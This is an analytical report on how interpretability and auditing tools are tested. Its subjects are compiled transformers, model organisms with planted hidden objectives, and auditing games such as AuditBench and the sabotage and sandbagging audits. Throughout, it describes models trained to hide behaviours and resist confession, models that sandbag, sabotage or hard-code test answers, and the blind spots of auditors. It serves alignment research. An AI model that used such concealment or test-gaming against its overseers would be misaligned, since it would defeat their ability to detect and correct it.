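In the same study, both kinds of subnetwork probing scored better than the neural network on faithfulness, which measures how well a method preserves the model's behaviour. Neither was clearly better at recovering the known connections, and the version for components was worse. Someone choosing between these methods by faithfulness alone would therefore not reliably get the one that finds the right circuit. Nobody can make this comparison in ordinary models, because the correct circuit isn't known.

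InterpBench also has fewer distinct circuits than models. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its models because they had the same circuits as 8 others. Making a realistic model with a reliable key is still difficult. When they tried to add models for 30 TracrBench programs, 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour.

Researchers still test new methods on the benchmark. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components and keeps only the strongest links. It was about as accurate as EAP-IG on 16 InterpBench models and used far less computation. This accuracy is surprising because CircuitLasso never intervenes on the model, and without known circuits to compare against, it would be hard to distinguish its results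 from chance correlations.

The most informative later result comes from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, which used both semi-synthetic models and an ordinary one. It tested whether AI agents could explain what each part did in 84 circuits from InterpBench. For the running-fraction model, a good answer would say that the first MLP detects "x" and the later head averages the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at describing the overall task, with 83% correct, and was narrowly best at describing individual components.

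The agents then explained a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Human judges marked eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because the logit lens showed the answer there, even when intervening on the component had little effect. Gemini had given the best explanations on the semi-synthetic models but gave the worst on this one, though one circuit is a small sample.

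### What a pass and a failure are worth

A failure on a compiled model should lower confidence in a tool much more than a success should raise it. Suppose that 95% of the tools that would work on a frontier model pass a test on compiled models, and that 70% of the tools that would not work pass as well. These figures are invented, but the second is high because compiled models are easy to read. A laboratory that starts out 50% confident in a tool should then be 58% confident after a pass:

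0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58

After a failure, its confidence should fall to 14%:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.14

The 95% depends on Thurnherr and Scheurer's stated assumption that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. This is plausible for most tools, since compiled models are smaller and tidier. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", but they allow that some methods may depend on properties that only trained models have. An SAE needs concepts that share dimensions, and EAP needs gradients of a reasonable size. A laboratory should therefore find out why a tool failed before rejecting it. This is much easier with a compiled model, because the known algorithm shows which step the tool got wrong.

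Passing a test on semi-synthetic models may be stronger evidence that a tool works than passing one on compiled models. The weights of semi-synthetic models are distributed much like those of ordinary trained transformers, and Gupta and colleagues found signs that their circuits are harder to find than those in the compiled originals. If only 40% of the bad tools passed this harder test, a pass would raise the laboratory's confidence in a tool from 50% to 70%. But both the 40% and the 70% are guesses, because nobody has an independent list of the tools that work on frontier models.

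### What semi-synthetic models leave out

Gupta and colleagues' benchmark is closer to an easy case for a tool, although they call it a "worst-case analysis", meaning that methods which fail on it will not work on the largest models. The IOI model has only six layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The largest model in Tan and colleagues' test set has 128 components and 1,520 connections, few enough for a program to try removing each one.

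Every model also performs a single task. *MIB* (2025), the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, notes that the tasks are relatively simple because people have to design the circuits by hand. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, and a tool has to separate those uses. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs because their single-task models have too few features for the result to mean much. Activation verbalizers like Anthropic's are even harder to test this way, because one adapted from a network that can only count the letter "x" could not write a description in English. If the laboratory with the clean result used an SAE or a verbalizer, the success of circuit-discovery methods on InterpBench would be almost no evidence that its tool works.

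These models also have no hidden behaviours. The person running the test knows the task and supplies inputs that exercise it, so the tool never has to discover that a behaviour exists. Researchers could make the test harder by compiling a program with a hidden behaviour. For example, the running-fraction program could output 0 whenever the letter "p" had appeared earlier, and the researchers could give the tool only inputs without a "p". Thurnherr and Riesen make a similar proposal, which is to train decompilers to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on.

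Such a program would show whether a tool can find a dormant rule in a small network. But its trigger would be one known letter, whereas a language model could recognise a test from many cues in the prompt. The rule would also be a line of code that someone wrote, and nobody knows how to write a hidden objective for office work in RASP.

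## Model organisms: models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can train something like a hidden objective into an ordinary language model, although they cannot compile one. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. It keeps nearly all of its parent model's abilities, such as chatting and writing code, but also has a deliberately planted behaviour.

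### Ways of planting a behaviour

Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it a little further on a small, specialised dataset. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 organisms this way from Llama 3.3 70B. Each plays PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant made by a fictitious company, Nexus Research, and has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation.

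Half of these organisms learned from demonstrations. The team had a version of Claude act as PRISM-4 and collected 3,000 conversations in which it clearly showed the behaviour. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the organism would act normally the rest of the time, then trained Llama to predict the assistant's replies.

The other half learned from synthetic documents. The team generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers caught PRISM-4 behaving this way. The documents describe the behaviour without demonstrating it. When a prompt later identifies the model as PRISM-4, the model behaves as they describe.

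A third method uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two replies, and training makes the "chosen" reply more likely relative to the "rejected" one. The usual technique, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ( β [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)] )

where Δ is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. For example, the prompt might ask what to cook tonight. The chosen reply suggests a risotto, and the rejected reply is much the same but suggests a curry. Both Δs start at 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. If training raises the risotto reply by 4 and lowers the curry reply by 6, and β is 0.05, the loss falls to 0.47. Since the two replies are otherwise alike, their style largely cancels out, and the model learns mostly from the difference that the researchers planted.

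Models with planted behaviours often admit to them when asked, which would make an audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore ran an automated search for prompts that produced confessions, sometimes supplying the first words of the model's reply. Another model rewrote these replies to remove the confession. The team trained some organisms on the rewritten replies and on conversations that showed the behaviour. For others, they also used the original confessions as negative examples, and these organisms confessed less. Organisms made from documents still confessed more readily than those made from demonstrations, and investigators found the planted behaviour more often in the document-based organisms.

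The team trained two separate changes to the weights, one for the behaviour and one for not disclosing it, then added them together. In a model that learned during ordinary training to hide an objective, the two would probably have developed together.

### What the answer key leaves out

The answer key for a model organism contains only the planted behaviour and the training data that produced it. Nobody knows how that training changed the model's computation, so the key can't list what every component does, as it can for a compiled transformer.

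One of the AuditBench behaviours is deferring to users. An organism that agrees with a user's mistake might represent the mistaken claim as true, or it might represent the claim as false and agree to please the user. It might also be playing PRISM-4 as an agreeable character, with no change to what it represents about the world. All three would produce the same transcripts. If an activation verbalizer reports that "the model wants the user's approval", researchers can check whether it has identified the behaviour, but not whether it has identified the motive.

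### From planted behaviours to real ones

*Lessons from building a model organism testbed* argues that if an interpretability team can use its white-box tools to solve a planted problem, that is evidence that the tools work. Such tests may also help researchers develop methods. Anthropic reports that methods from an exercise with a planted hidden objective informed its later audits of production models.

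This argument also requires that planted and naturally arising behaviours look alike inside the model, at least in the activations the tool reads. Otherwise, a tool might succeed by detecting traces of the planting rather than the behaviour itself.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the premise. It tested whether facts implanted through synthetic documents become like the model's other knowledge. Often, the models used the facts in reasoning several steps removed and kept to them when challenged, and probes showed that they represented the facts much like genuine knowledge. But implanted facts that contradicted basic world knowledge were brittle and were represented differently from genuine knowledge. By analogy, a planted objective that conflicts with the rest of a model's training might be unusually easy to spot.

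Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, give another, more general reason to doubt the premise. AI companies train models on the internet and then on a diverse mixture of tasks, whereas many safety experiments train on very specific data. Such narrow training doesn't constrain most of what the model does, so it can have odd side effects.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found one of these side effects. They ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position:

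δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

The texts had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, but when the researchers converted δ into tokens, using the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope, the tokens pointed to the training data. With Patchscope, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned models with δ. One organism had learned false facts about baking, and when they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a method for baking cakes.

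The study covered 33 organisms, based on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that received these readings and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of the organisms. With the readings but no prompts, the agent identified it in 82%. An agent without the readings did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model that shifts all its activations slightly towards cakes will predict every document a little better. Training never penalises the shift, because no documents are about anything else. To test this, the researchers replaced the component of each activation along δ with the original model's value. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

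Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten documents made a large difference. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the general topic. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain its weaker traces.

These traces are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' findings. An organism could represent a false baking fact exactly as it represents true ones, and also have a constant shift towards cakes. A tool that detects the shift would get the right answer without reading the belief.

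In a smaller test in the same study, broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. This result matters most for a release decision because a laboratory's release candidate has been through broad training, so the 91% is a poor guide to what the same tool would find in it. Cloud and Slocum partly defend narrow organisms by suggesting that a tendency to scheme might be noticeable even when a model has nothing to scheme about, in which case a real misaligned model would carry a similar trace. This is a conjecture, and a laboratory could not rely on it when clearing a model.

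### The Model Organism Lottery

The next step was to vary the planting method while keeping the behaviour fixed. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (first published in July 2026 and extended in October), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues made 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. They planted three harmless quirks: giving false baking advice (such as setting the oven to 450°F), favouring Italian food, and repeatedly bringing up submarines when the subject is military.

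The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. For six of these, they trained the model further after its normal training had finished, using demonstrations, synthetic documents or preference pairs, each either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, they added quirky preference pairs to the roughly 378,000 pairs in OLMo's own DPO training, with the quirky pairs making up less than 2.5% of the total. This "integrated" version is closer to how a behaviour might arise by accident, since there is no separate step in which the model learns only the quirk.

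Quirks that appear more often are easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the length and learning rate of each training run until every version of the same quirk appeared about equally often. On relevant prompts, the false baking facts appeared in roughly 30% of replies, the preference for Italian food in 12%, and the submarine quirk in 75%. All three were very rare on unrelated prompts.

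They also trained 96 students, which are clean models that learn from the replies of a quirky teacher. Each student's teacher was built on the other base model. Most of the teachers were trained organisms, and the rest were ordinary models prompted to show the quirk.

The main test used activation oracles, a kind of activation verbalizer. The researchers ran each organism and its clean reference model on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and gave the differences in activations to an oracle, which described them in words. An AI investigator that did not know the quirk read 250 descriptions at a time and guessed what fine-tuning had changed. AI judges then compared its guesses with the actual quirk.

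| Organisms | Average accuracy with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained organisms | 41.1% |
| The integrated versions among them | 10.8% |
| Students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students whose teachers learned from demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students whose teachers learned from synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students whose teachers learned from preference pairs | 5.6% |

These figures somewhat overstate the oracle's performance, because they come from whichever of two layers worked better for each model. A real investigator would have to choose a layer without knowing the answer.

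The drop from 41.1% to 16.3% is unlikely to be due to how often the quirk appears, because the students showed it about as often as their teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data leaves a mark on the teacher. A student trains only on the teacher's replies, which express the quirk in the teacher's ordinary style, so it would learn the quirk without the mark. But distillation also changes the base model, and nobody has yet separated the two effects by distilling an organism into a student with the same base model.

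Other tools gave equally uneven results. In the last layer of one OLMo organism, which had learned from demonstrations alone, the logit lens put a total probability of 0.69 on submarine-related tokens. In the integrated version the total was 0.03, although the two models mentioned submarines about equally often. The ranking of planting methods changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between the two base models. Generating the training data differently also changed the scores. Shuffling the data made little difference, at least for the baking quirk, so most of this variation is probably not random noise from training.

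SAEs did worst. They were left out of the main results because they scored above the level expected from noise on only one of twelve organisms, and barely. The researchers tested a single pre-trained SAE with about 16,000 features, so a larger one might do better.

One result conflicts with the work of Minder and colleagues. When Szablewski's team mixed in unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two, and barely changed in four. The results may differ because Szablewski's team kept the strength of the quirk constant, while mixing in the earlier study sometimes also weakened the implanted facts, making them harder to detect. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that mixed data makes an organism more realistic.

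#### The clean reference model

The strongest results generally required a reference model, a version of the organism without the quirk. Subtracting its activations from the organism's removes what the two models share and leaves mainly what the planting changed. With only the organism's activations, the tools performed much worse, and the differences between planting methods followed a different pattern.

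A laboratory checking a new model has no clean reference model to compare it with. It could use an earlier checkpoint, but after months of further training, a hidden objective would be one of thousands of differences between the two. The earlier checkpoint might also have the objective already, in which case subtracting one model from the other would remove the evidence. A tool that needs a clean reference model therefore has an advantage in these tests that it would not have before a release.

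#### Small models and harmless quirks

With 1 billion parameters, the models are probably too small for sophisticated deception, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a hidden objective. Larger models may represent such behaviours more clearly, which would help the tools, or conceal them better. The integrated method also changes only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that arise earlier to be harder to detect, but have not tested this.

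These limits make 10.8% a bad estimate of how well an activation oracle would do on a frontier model. They weaken the comparison between planting methods much less. If the score for the same quirk can change this much with the training recipe, a tool's success rate on organisms from one recipe can't be taken as its general success rate.

### Leaked training data

Planting a behaviour can also leave traces in what a model writes. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported two or three weeks of exploratory work testing several public sets of organisms. These included the AuditBench models made by training Qwen 14B on synthetic documents. The researchers collected 18,584 completions without telling the models that they were PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the completions mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus anyway. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the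 flattery organism answered that it was PRISM-4 and its habit of offering personalised praise.

In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. These figures imply that about 3% of all completions revealed the hidden behaviour unprompted. An investigator could expect about three of these in a hundred completions and would not need an interpretability tool to discover the behaviour.

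Arcadia Alignment also argued that planting a behaviour damages models more generally. Most of the organisms had less consistent preferences than their parent models, followed instructions less well and were worse at predicting web text. Many still did well on a standard test of knowledge. One organism used its reasoning section properly only 56% of the time, against 100% for its parent.

Replies below the post dispute most of this. One of AuditBench's creators explained that the team deliberately trained the Qwen organisms without reasoning and in a new format, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning. The creator added that AuditBench's core results came from the Llama organisms. Another commenter objected that predicting web text is a poor measure of a chat model, and that organisms trained to flatter or speak poetically will naturally follow instructions less precisely. This commenter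 took the loss of consistent preferences more seriously, and agreed that conspicuous quirks are a problem for tests of auditing.

The replies are persuasive about general damage, but they do not explain away the leakage. The 15.2% figure applies only to the Qwen models made from documents, but another team reported in the comments that it had found similar leakage in many other public organisms. The leakage also matters for white-box tools, because a model prone to mentioning PRISM-4 in any conversation may well represent it in activations where a more natural model would not.

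*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking for such problems before using an organism to test a tool. The organism should show the behaviour reliably and keep the abilities of its parent model. On general prompts, its prose and activations should not contain obvious, unrealistic signals. According to the paper's survey of past work, *The Model Organism Lottery* and an earlier study of hidden objectives reported only how often the behaviour appeared.

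### Organisms that are harder to crack

Other researchers have focused on making organisms more difficult, as in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026). Eliciting latent knowledge means recovering information that a model has but withholds from a less knowledgeable overseer. The paper's organism looks for security flaws in code. It reports the kinds that a weaker overseer model would usually find and withholds the kinds that the overseer would usually miss.

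They argue that such an organism needs three properties. Selectivity means it withholds answers only where the overseer would fail too. Robustness means it keeps withholding them when people try to get them out. Retention means it still has the knowledge. Without retention, we could learn nothing about a method from its failure to recover an answer, because there might be no answer left to recover.

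The earlier organisms rebuilt for the study each lacked at least one of these properties. Several revealed what they had been trained to withhold after a few rounds of questioning or a little further training on unrelated conversations. The new organism kept withholding under every kind of prompting in the study and after moderate amounts of further training, although longer training eventually made it stop. In its hidden reasoning, it still identified the flaws about as often as the original model did.

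That reasoning is useful for testing interpretability tools because it independently records what the model had worked out when it gave a false answer. Researchers could withhold the reasoning from a white-box tool and check whether the tool recovers the flaw from the activations alone. This would still be easier than detecting a secret the model never writes down, because the model is processing text that already states the flaw.

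Finke and colleagues did not try white-box methods. They trained the organism with knowledge of most of the tests it would face, so it may fail against other tests. In its reasoning, the organism treats withholding as a policy to follow and mentions no larger aim of misleading anyone, so there may be no hidden objective for a tool to find.

### Realism and severity

Arcadia Alignment distinguishes between a model organism's severity and its realism. Severity is how strongly and reliably the model shows the planted behaviour in the situations where it should. Realism is how likely such a model is to arise, which depends on whether a developer might plausibly train a model that way and whether the model otherwise behaves like one a developer might release.

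Estimating a miss rate requires realism, because a miss rate is a share of some population of models. If a behaviour can arise in several ways, the overall rate is

miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

where each m is the tool's miss rate for one way in which the behaviour arises, and each w is the share of real cases that arise in that way. Treating the accuracies in *The Model Organism Lottery* as detection rates, which is only roughly right, activation oracles miss about 59% of quirks in trained organisms overall and 89% in the integrated versions. If half of real cases resembled each group, the miss rate would be 74%.

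Nobody knows the real shares, and a benchmark's designers set them by default when they decide how many organisms of each kind to build. In AuditBench, half of the organisms learned their behaviour from documents, so an average over the benchmark gives those organisms half the weight.

Model organisms for worst-case tests do not need to be realistic. Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, explains that they are supposed to be harder than the real problem, so that a method that works on them can be expected to work on real models too. One reader objected that hoping for this is bad security practice. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe the organism is harder.

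Those reasons must apply to the tool being tested. Ward counts AuditBench as a worst-case suite, and its organisms may well be harder to question than a real misaligned model, because their creators trained them not to confess. But that training is no reason to expect the organisms to be harder for a tool that compares activations. The traces Minder and colleagues found suggest that organisms made by narrow fine-tuning could be easier for such a tool than real cases.

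Severity in Arcadia Alignment's sense can even make a worst-case test too easy, because an organism that shows its behaviour in every relevant conversation gives the tool more chances to find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, quirks that appeared more often tended to be easier to detect, although the quirks also differed in other ways. A harder test would use a planted behaviour that rarely occurs but has serious consequences when it does.

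The laboratory with the clean result could produce better evidence than most outside researchers because it controls its own training process. It could add planted data to the ordinary post-training of several smaller models, then run its tool on them exactly as it did on the release candidate, with no clean reference model. It could also add students of models trained on preference pairs, which would take fewer resources. In their project summary, Szablewski and colleagues warn that integrated training does not fully solve the problem of realism, and they caution against reading much into the result from a single organism. Testing several organisms would give the laboratory a range of miss rates. Clearing a model on the basis of the lowest rate would be reckless while nobody knows which organisms real hidden objectives resemble.

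## Auditing games: whether a tool helps someone find the problem

The AI investigator in *The Model Organism Lottery* had to guess each quirk without exchanging messages with the model. A laboratory's interpretability team, by contrast, chooses prompts, decides which outputs to read, and follows up hunches before writing a conclusion. A tool can give such a team good evidence that nobody notices, or plausible noise that takes a week to investigate, so an auditing game tests the tool and its user together.

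### The rules

One group, often called the red team, trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. An auditor, or blue team, tries to find out what is wrong with the model without knowing what the red team planted. The organisers decide whether the auditor gets black-box or white-box access, and some also provide the training data. A judge who knows the answer decides whether the auditor's report is right.

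Auditing games come from a proposal that circulated among alignment researchers in 2021. An attacker would plant the most serious flaw it could hide in a model, and an auditor who had never seen the original model would have to describe the flaw. The long-term aim was to automate the auditor. One early reader pointed out that every language model has many faults that nobody planted, so an auditor could report real problems and still miss the planted one.

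Auditing games differ in what the auditor must do to win. In some, the auditor must identify which of several models the red team has tampered with. In others, the auditor knows that the model has a hidden behaviour and must describe it, or must find the motive behind odd behaviours that are already visible. The laboratory with the clean result doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so its situation is closest to the first kind of game.

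### Games with human auditors

Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to give whatever replies it predicted reward models would score highly, and to hide this motive. Reward models are networks that score a language model's replies during training. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not.

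The winning teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the result can't show how much the weights contributed. They used SAEs among other techniques. Anthropic later explained that interpretability tools had worked in its earlier experiments by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data. A follow-up with automated auditors supports this. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, and failed with one whose training data left out the documents that had planted the objective. The SAE may have been working as a complicated search engine for those documents. That would still be useful to a laboratory, but only if a hidden objective comes from particular documents that someone can find.

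*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in the UK in which a blue team tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Black-box access was not enough for the team to identify them. Methods for drawing out hidden ability sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so using them as a detector would have produced false alarms. SAEs and probes showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging. The paper says that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the techniques would have won the game.

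The auditor did better in a game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two clean ones for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits before release, then had two hours to study the results. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both clean models.

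Random guessing would sort all five models correctly one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the task was fairly easy. Nobody had trained the sabotaging models to conceal what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Bowman also knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. The audit relied on transcripts, so it is better evidence for careful black-box testing than for any interpretability tool.

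### AuditBench

Games with human auditors are expensive, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human auditor with AI agents. One of them found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. AuditBench, published in February 2026, lets researchers compare tools on many more models.

The targets are the 56 PRISM-4 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which can chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it must submit ten guesses, and it wins if another model judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times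 for each combination of target and tool set, so each overall figure below is based on about 900 investigations.

| Available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

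The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's reply. All three relied on a helper model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat.

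Steering towards honesty was the worst of the five white-box tools. The others were another form of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target:

| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating discreet replies | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
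| Demonstrations | Imitating discreet replies | Within 1 point, at about 34% |
| Documents | Also penalised for confessing | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | Also penalised for confessing | 3.8 points lower |

White-box tools therefore improved results on the class of models that was easiest to audit and made them slightly worse on the harder classes. Even on the easiest class, text completion with a helper reached 86.6%, far above the white-box average.

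That lead may partly reflect how the models were made. A model trained on thousands of raw documents about its own behaviour is likely to reproduce some of them when it continues raw text. On the models that learned from demonstrations and were penalised for confessing, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. If real models with hidden objectives resemble those models, the AuditBench results are discouraging for black-box tools as well.

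Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. One model argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with text completion with a helper. SAEs helped because they showed active features for AI governance, and the investigator then asked about policy. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but user sampling did, because the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic.

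### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

While developing these tools, Sheshadri and colleagues gave individual outputs to a model that knew the planted behaviour and asked it whether each one pointed to that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the investigator's success rate, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The investigator never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the investigator had prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

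Other tools distracted the investigators. Those that read summaries of automated tests questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Many used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviour, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty confessed to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, which misled investigators.

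The hardest step was turning a clue into the right guess. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its SAE features included a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for the cheating.

The same thing happened in the sabotage game. The automated agent nearly always mentioned the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it identified only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. Averaging over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour, hid the evidence about the other two. Bowman found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

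A simple formula shows how a tool can supply evidence without improving the result:

success rate = e·u + (1 − e)·b

Here e is the share of runs in which the tool's output contains real evidence, u is the success rate in those runs, and b is the success rate in the others. Suppose an investigator succeeds 35% of the time with chat alone. A new tool produces evidence in 60% of runs, and the investigator succeeds in half of those. In the remaining runs it succeeds only 20% of the time, because studying the tool's output leaves it less room for questions. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38%, only 3 points higher than with chat alone.

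Whether a tool helps also depends on the type of question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that these verbalizers beat other interpretability tools on models trained to keep a secret, such as a forbidden word. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a simple strategy works in that setting. The investigator looks at the concepts active just before the model replies and picks one that appears nowhere in the prompt. In AuditBench there is usually no single word to find. An investigator can see signs of a pattern, such as the model becoming more enthusiastic over a long conversation, and still describe it wrongly.

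### The game for natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the hidden objective from the Marks game to test natural language autoencoders. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study claimed that reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as wanting chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason.

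The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, its report had to establish that the target had information about these preferences as a documented flaw in reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough. Without access to the training data, auditors with a natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of games, while those without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the verbalizer over the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models.

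This is the strongest result for a white-box tool in any of these games. The auditors could not have won by finding the incriminating documents, and the text used to train the autoencoder did not contain them. SAEs trained on similarly general text did not help. They had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those preferences.

Two features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. First, the autoencoder started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that its training brought out this knowledge. A laboratory could also copy its own model, so it could still use the method, but a description might draw on what the copy had learned instead of on the activation being described. Second, the team read activations from just before the middle of the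 model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer often identified particular preferences but never mentioned reward models. A laboratory looking for an unknown objective would have no such research to guide its choice of layer.

Third, every game used the same target model. The 12% to 15% therefore measures how often repeated attempts on one model succeeded, and it doesn't estimate what share of affected models an auditor would catch.

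When the auditor could search the documents from the target's first stage of training, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Auditors who could search all of the training data did worse than those who could search only the first-stage documents. The auditors with full access expected the problem to come from the later stages and spent most of their effort there.

### What a well-designed game includes

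A game should measure what a tool adds to the methods a laboratory already has. The gain over a black-box baseline is

gain = success rate with black-box methods and the tool − success rate with black-box methods alone

with the same investigator, targets and budget in both conditions. A weak baseline makes almost any tool look useful. On AuditBench's easiest class, white-box tools gained 6.7 points over chat, but they were 39.7 points behind text completion with a helper. The budget needs attention too. AuditBench limits what the investigator writes, but not what its tools return, so a helper that brings back 100 replies shows the investigator far more of the target than chat does.

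AuditBench also gave the investigator only one additional tool at a time. A laboratory would use several, and a tool with a lower success rate could still be useful if it exposed models the others missed. Only a game that combines the tools can show whether it does. For example, if text completion exposes 58 of 100 affected models and an SAE exposes 40, the SAE adds nothing when all 40 are among the 58, but the two together expose 73 when 15 of the 40 are new.

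Auditing games need clean models, with no planted behaviour, because an auditor who suspects everything will never miss a problem. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator is told to look for one and gets ten guesses, with no penalty for the nine wrong ones. An investigator that listed the same ten common faults for every model would score 21% if the list happened to include three of the 14 behaviours.

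The problem gets worse when a laboratory repeats an audit. If each attempt finds the objective 13% of the time, ten independent attempts will find it at least once about 75% of the time. But the team would also have as many as nine other reports, perhaps describing different problems, and no judge to say which was right. If auditing a clean model also produced a convincing false report in 13% of attempts, ten attempts would produce at least one about 75% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had only an affected target, so they did not measure how often audits of clean models produce false reports.

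The organisers should also fix the scoring rules before anyone sees the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted an automated judge's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs, and then kept those instructions unchanged for all the runs. However, they had also added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the target's internals, because an earlier judge had undervalued it. The rule is reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence the new tool produces, so a stricter design would have had outsiders write it.

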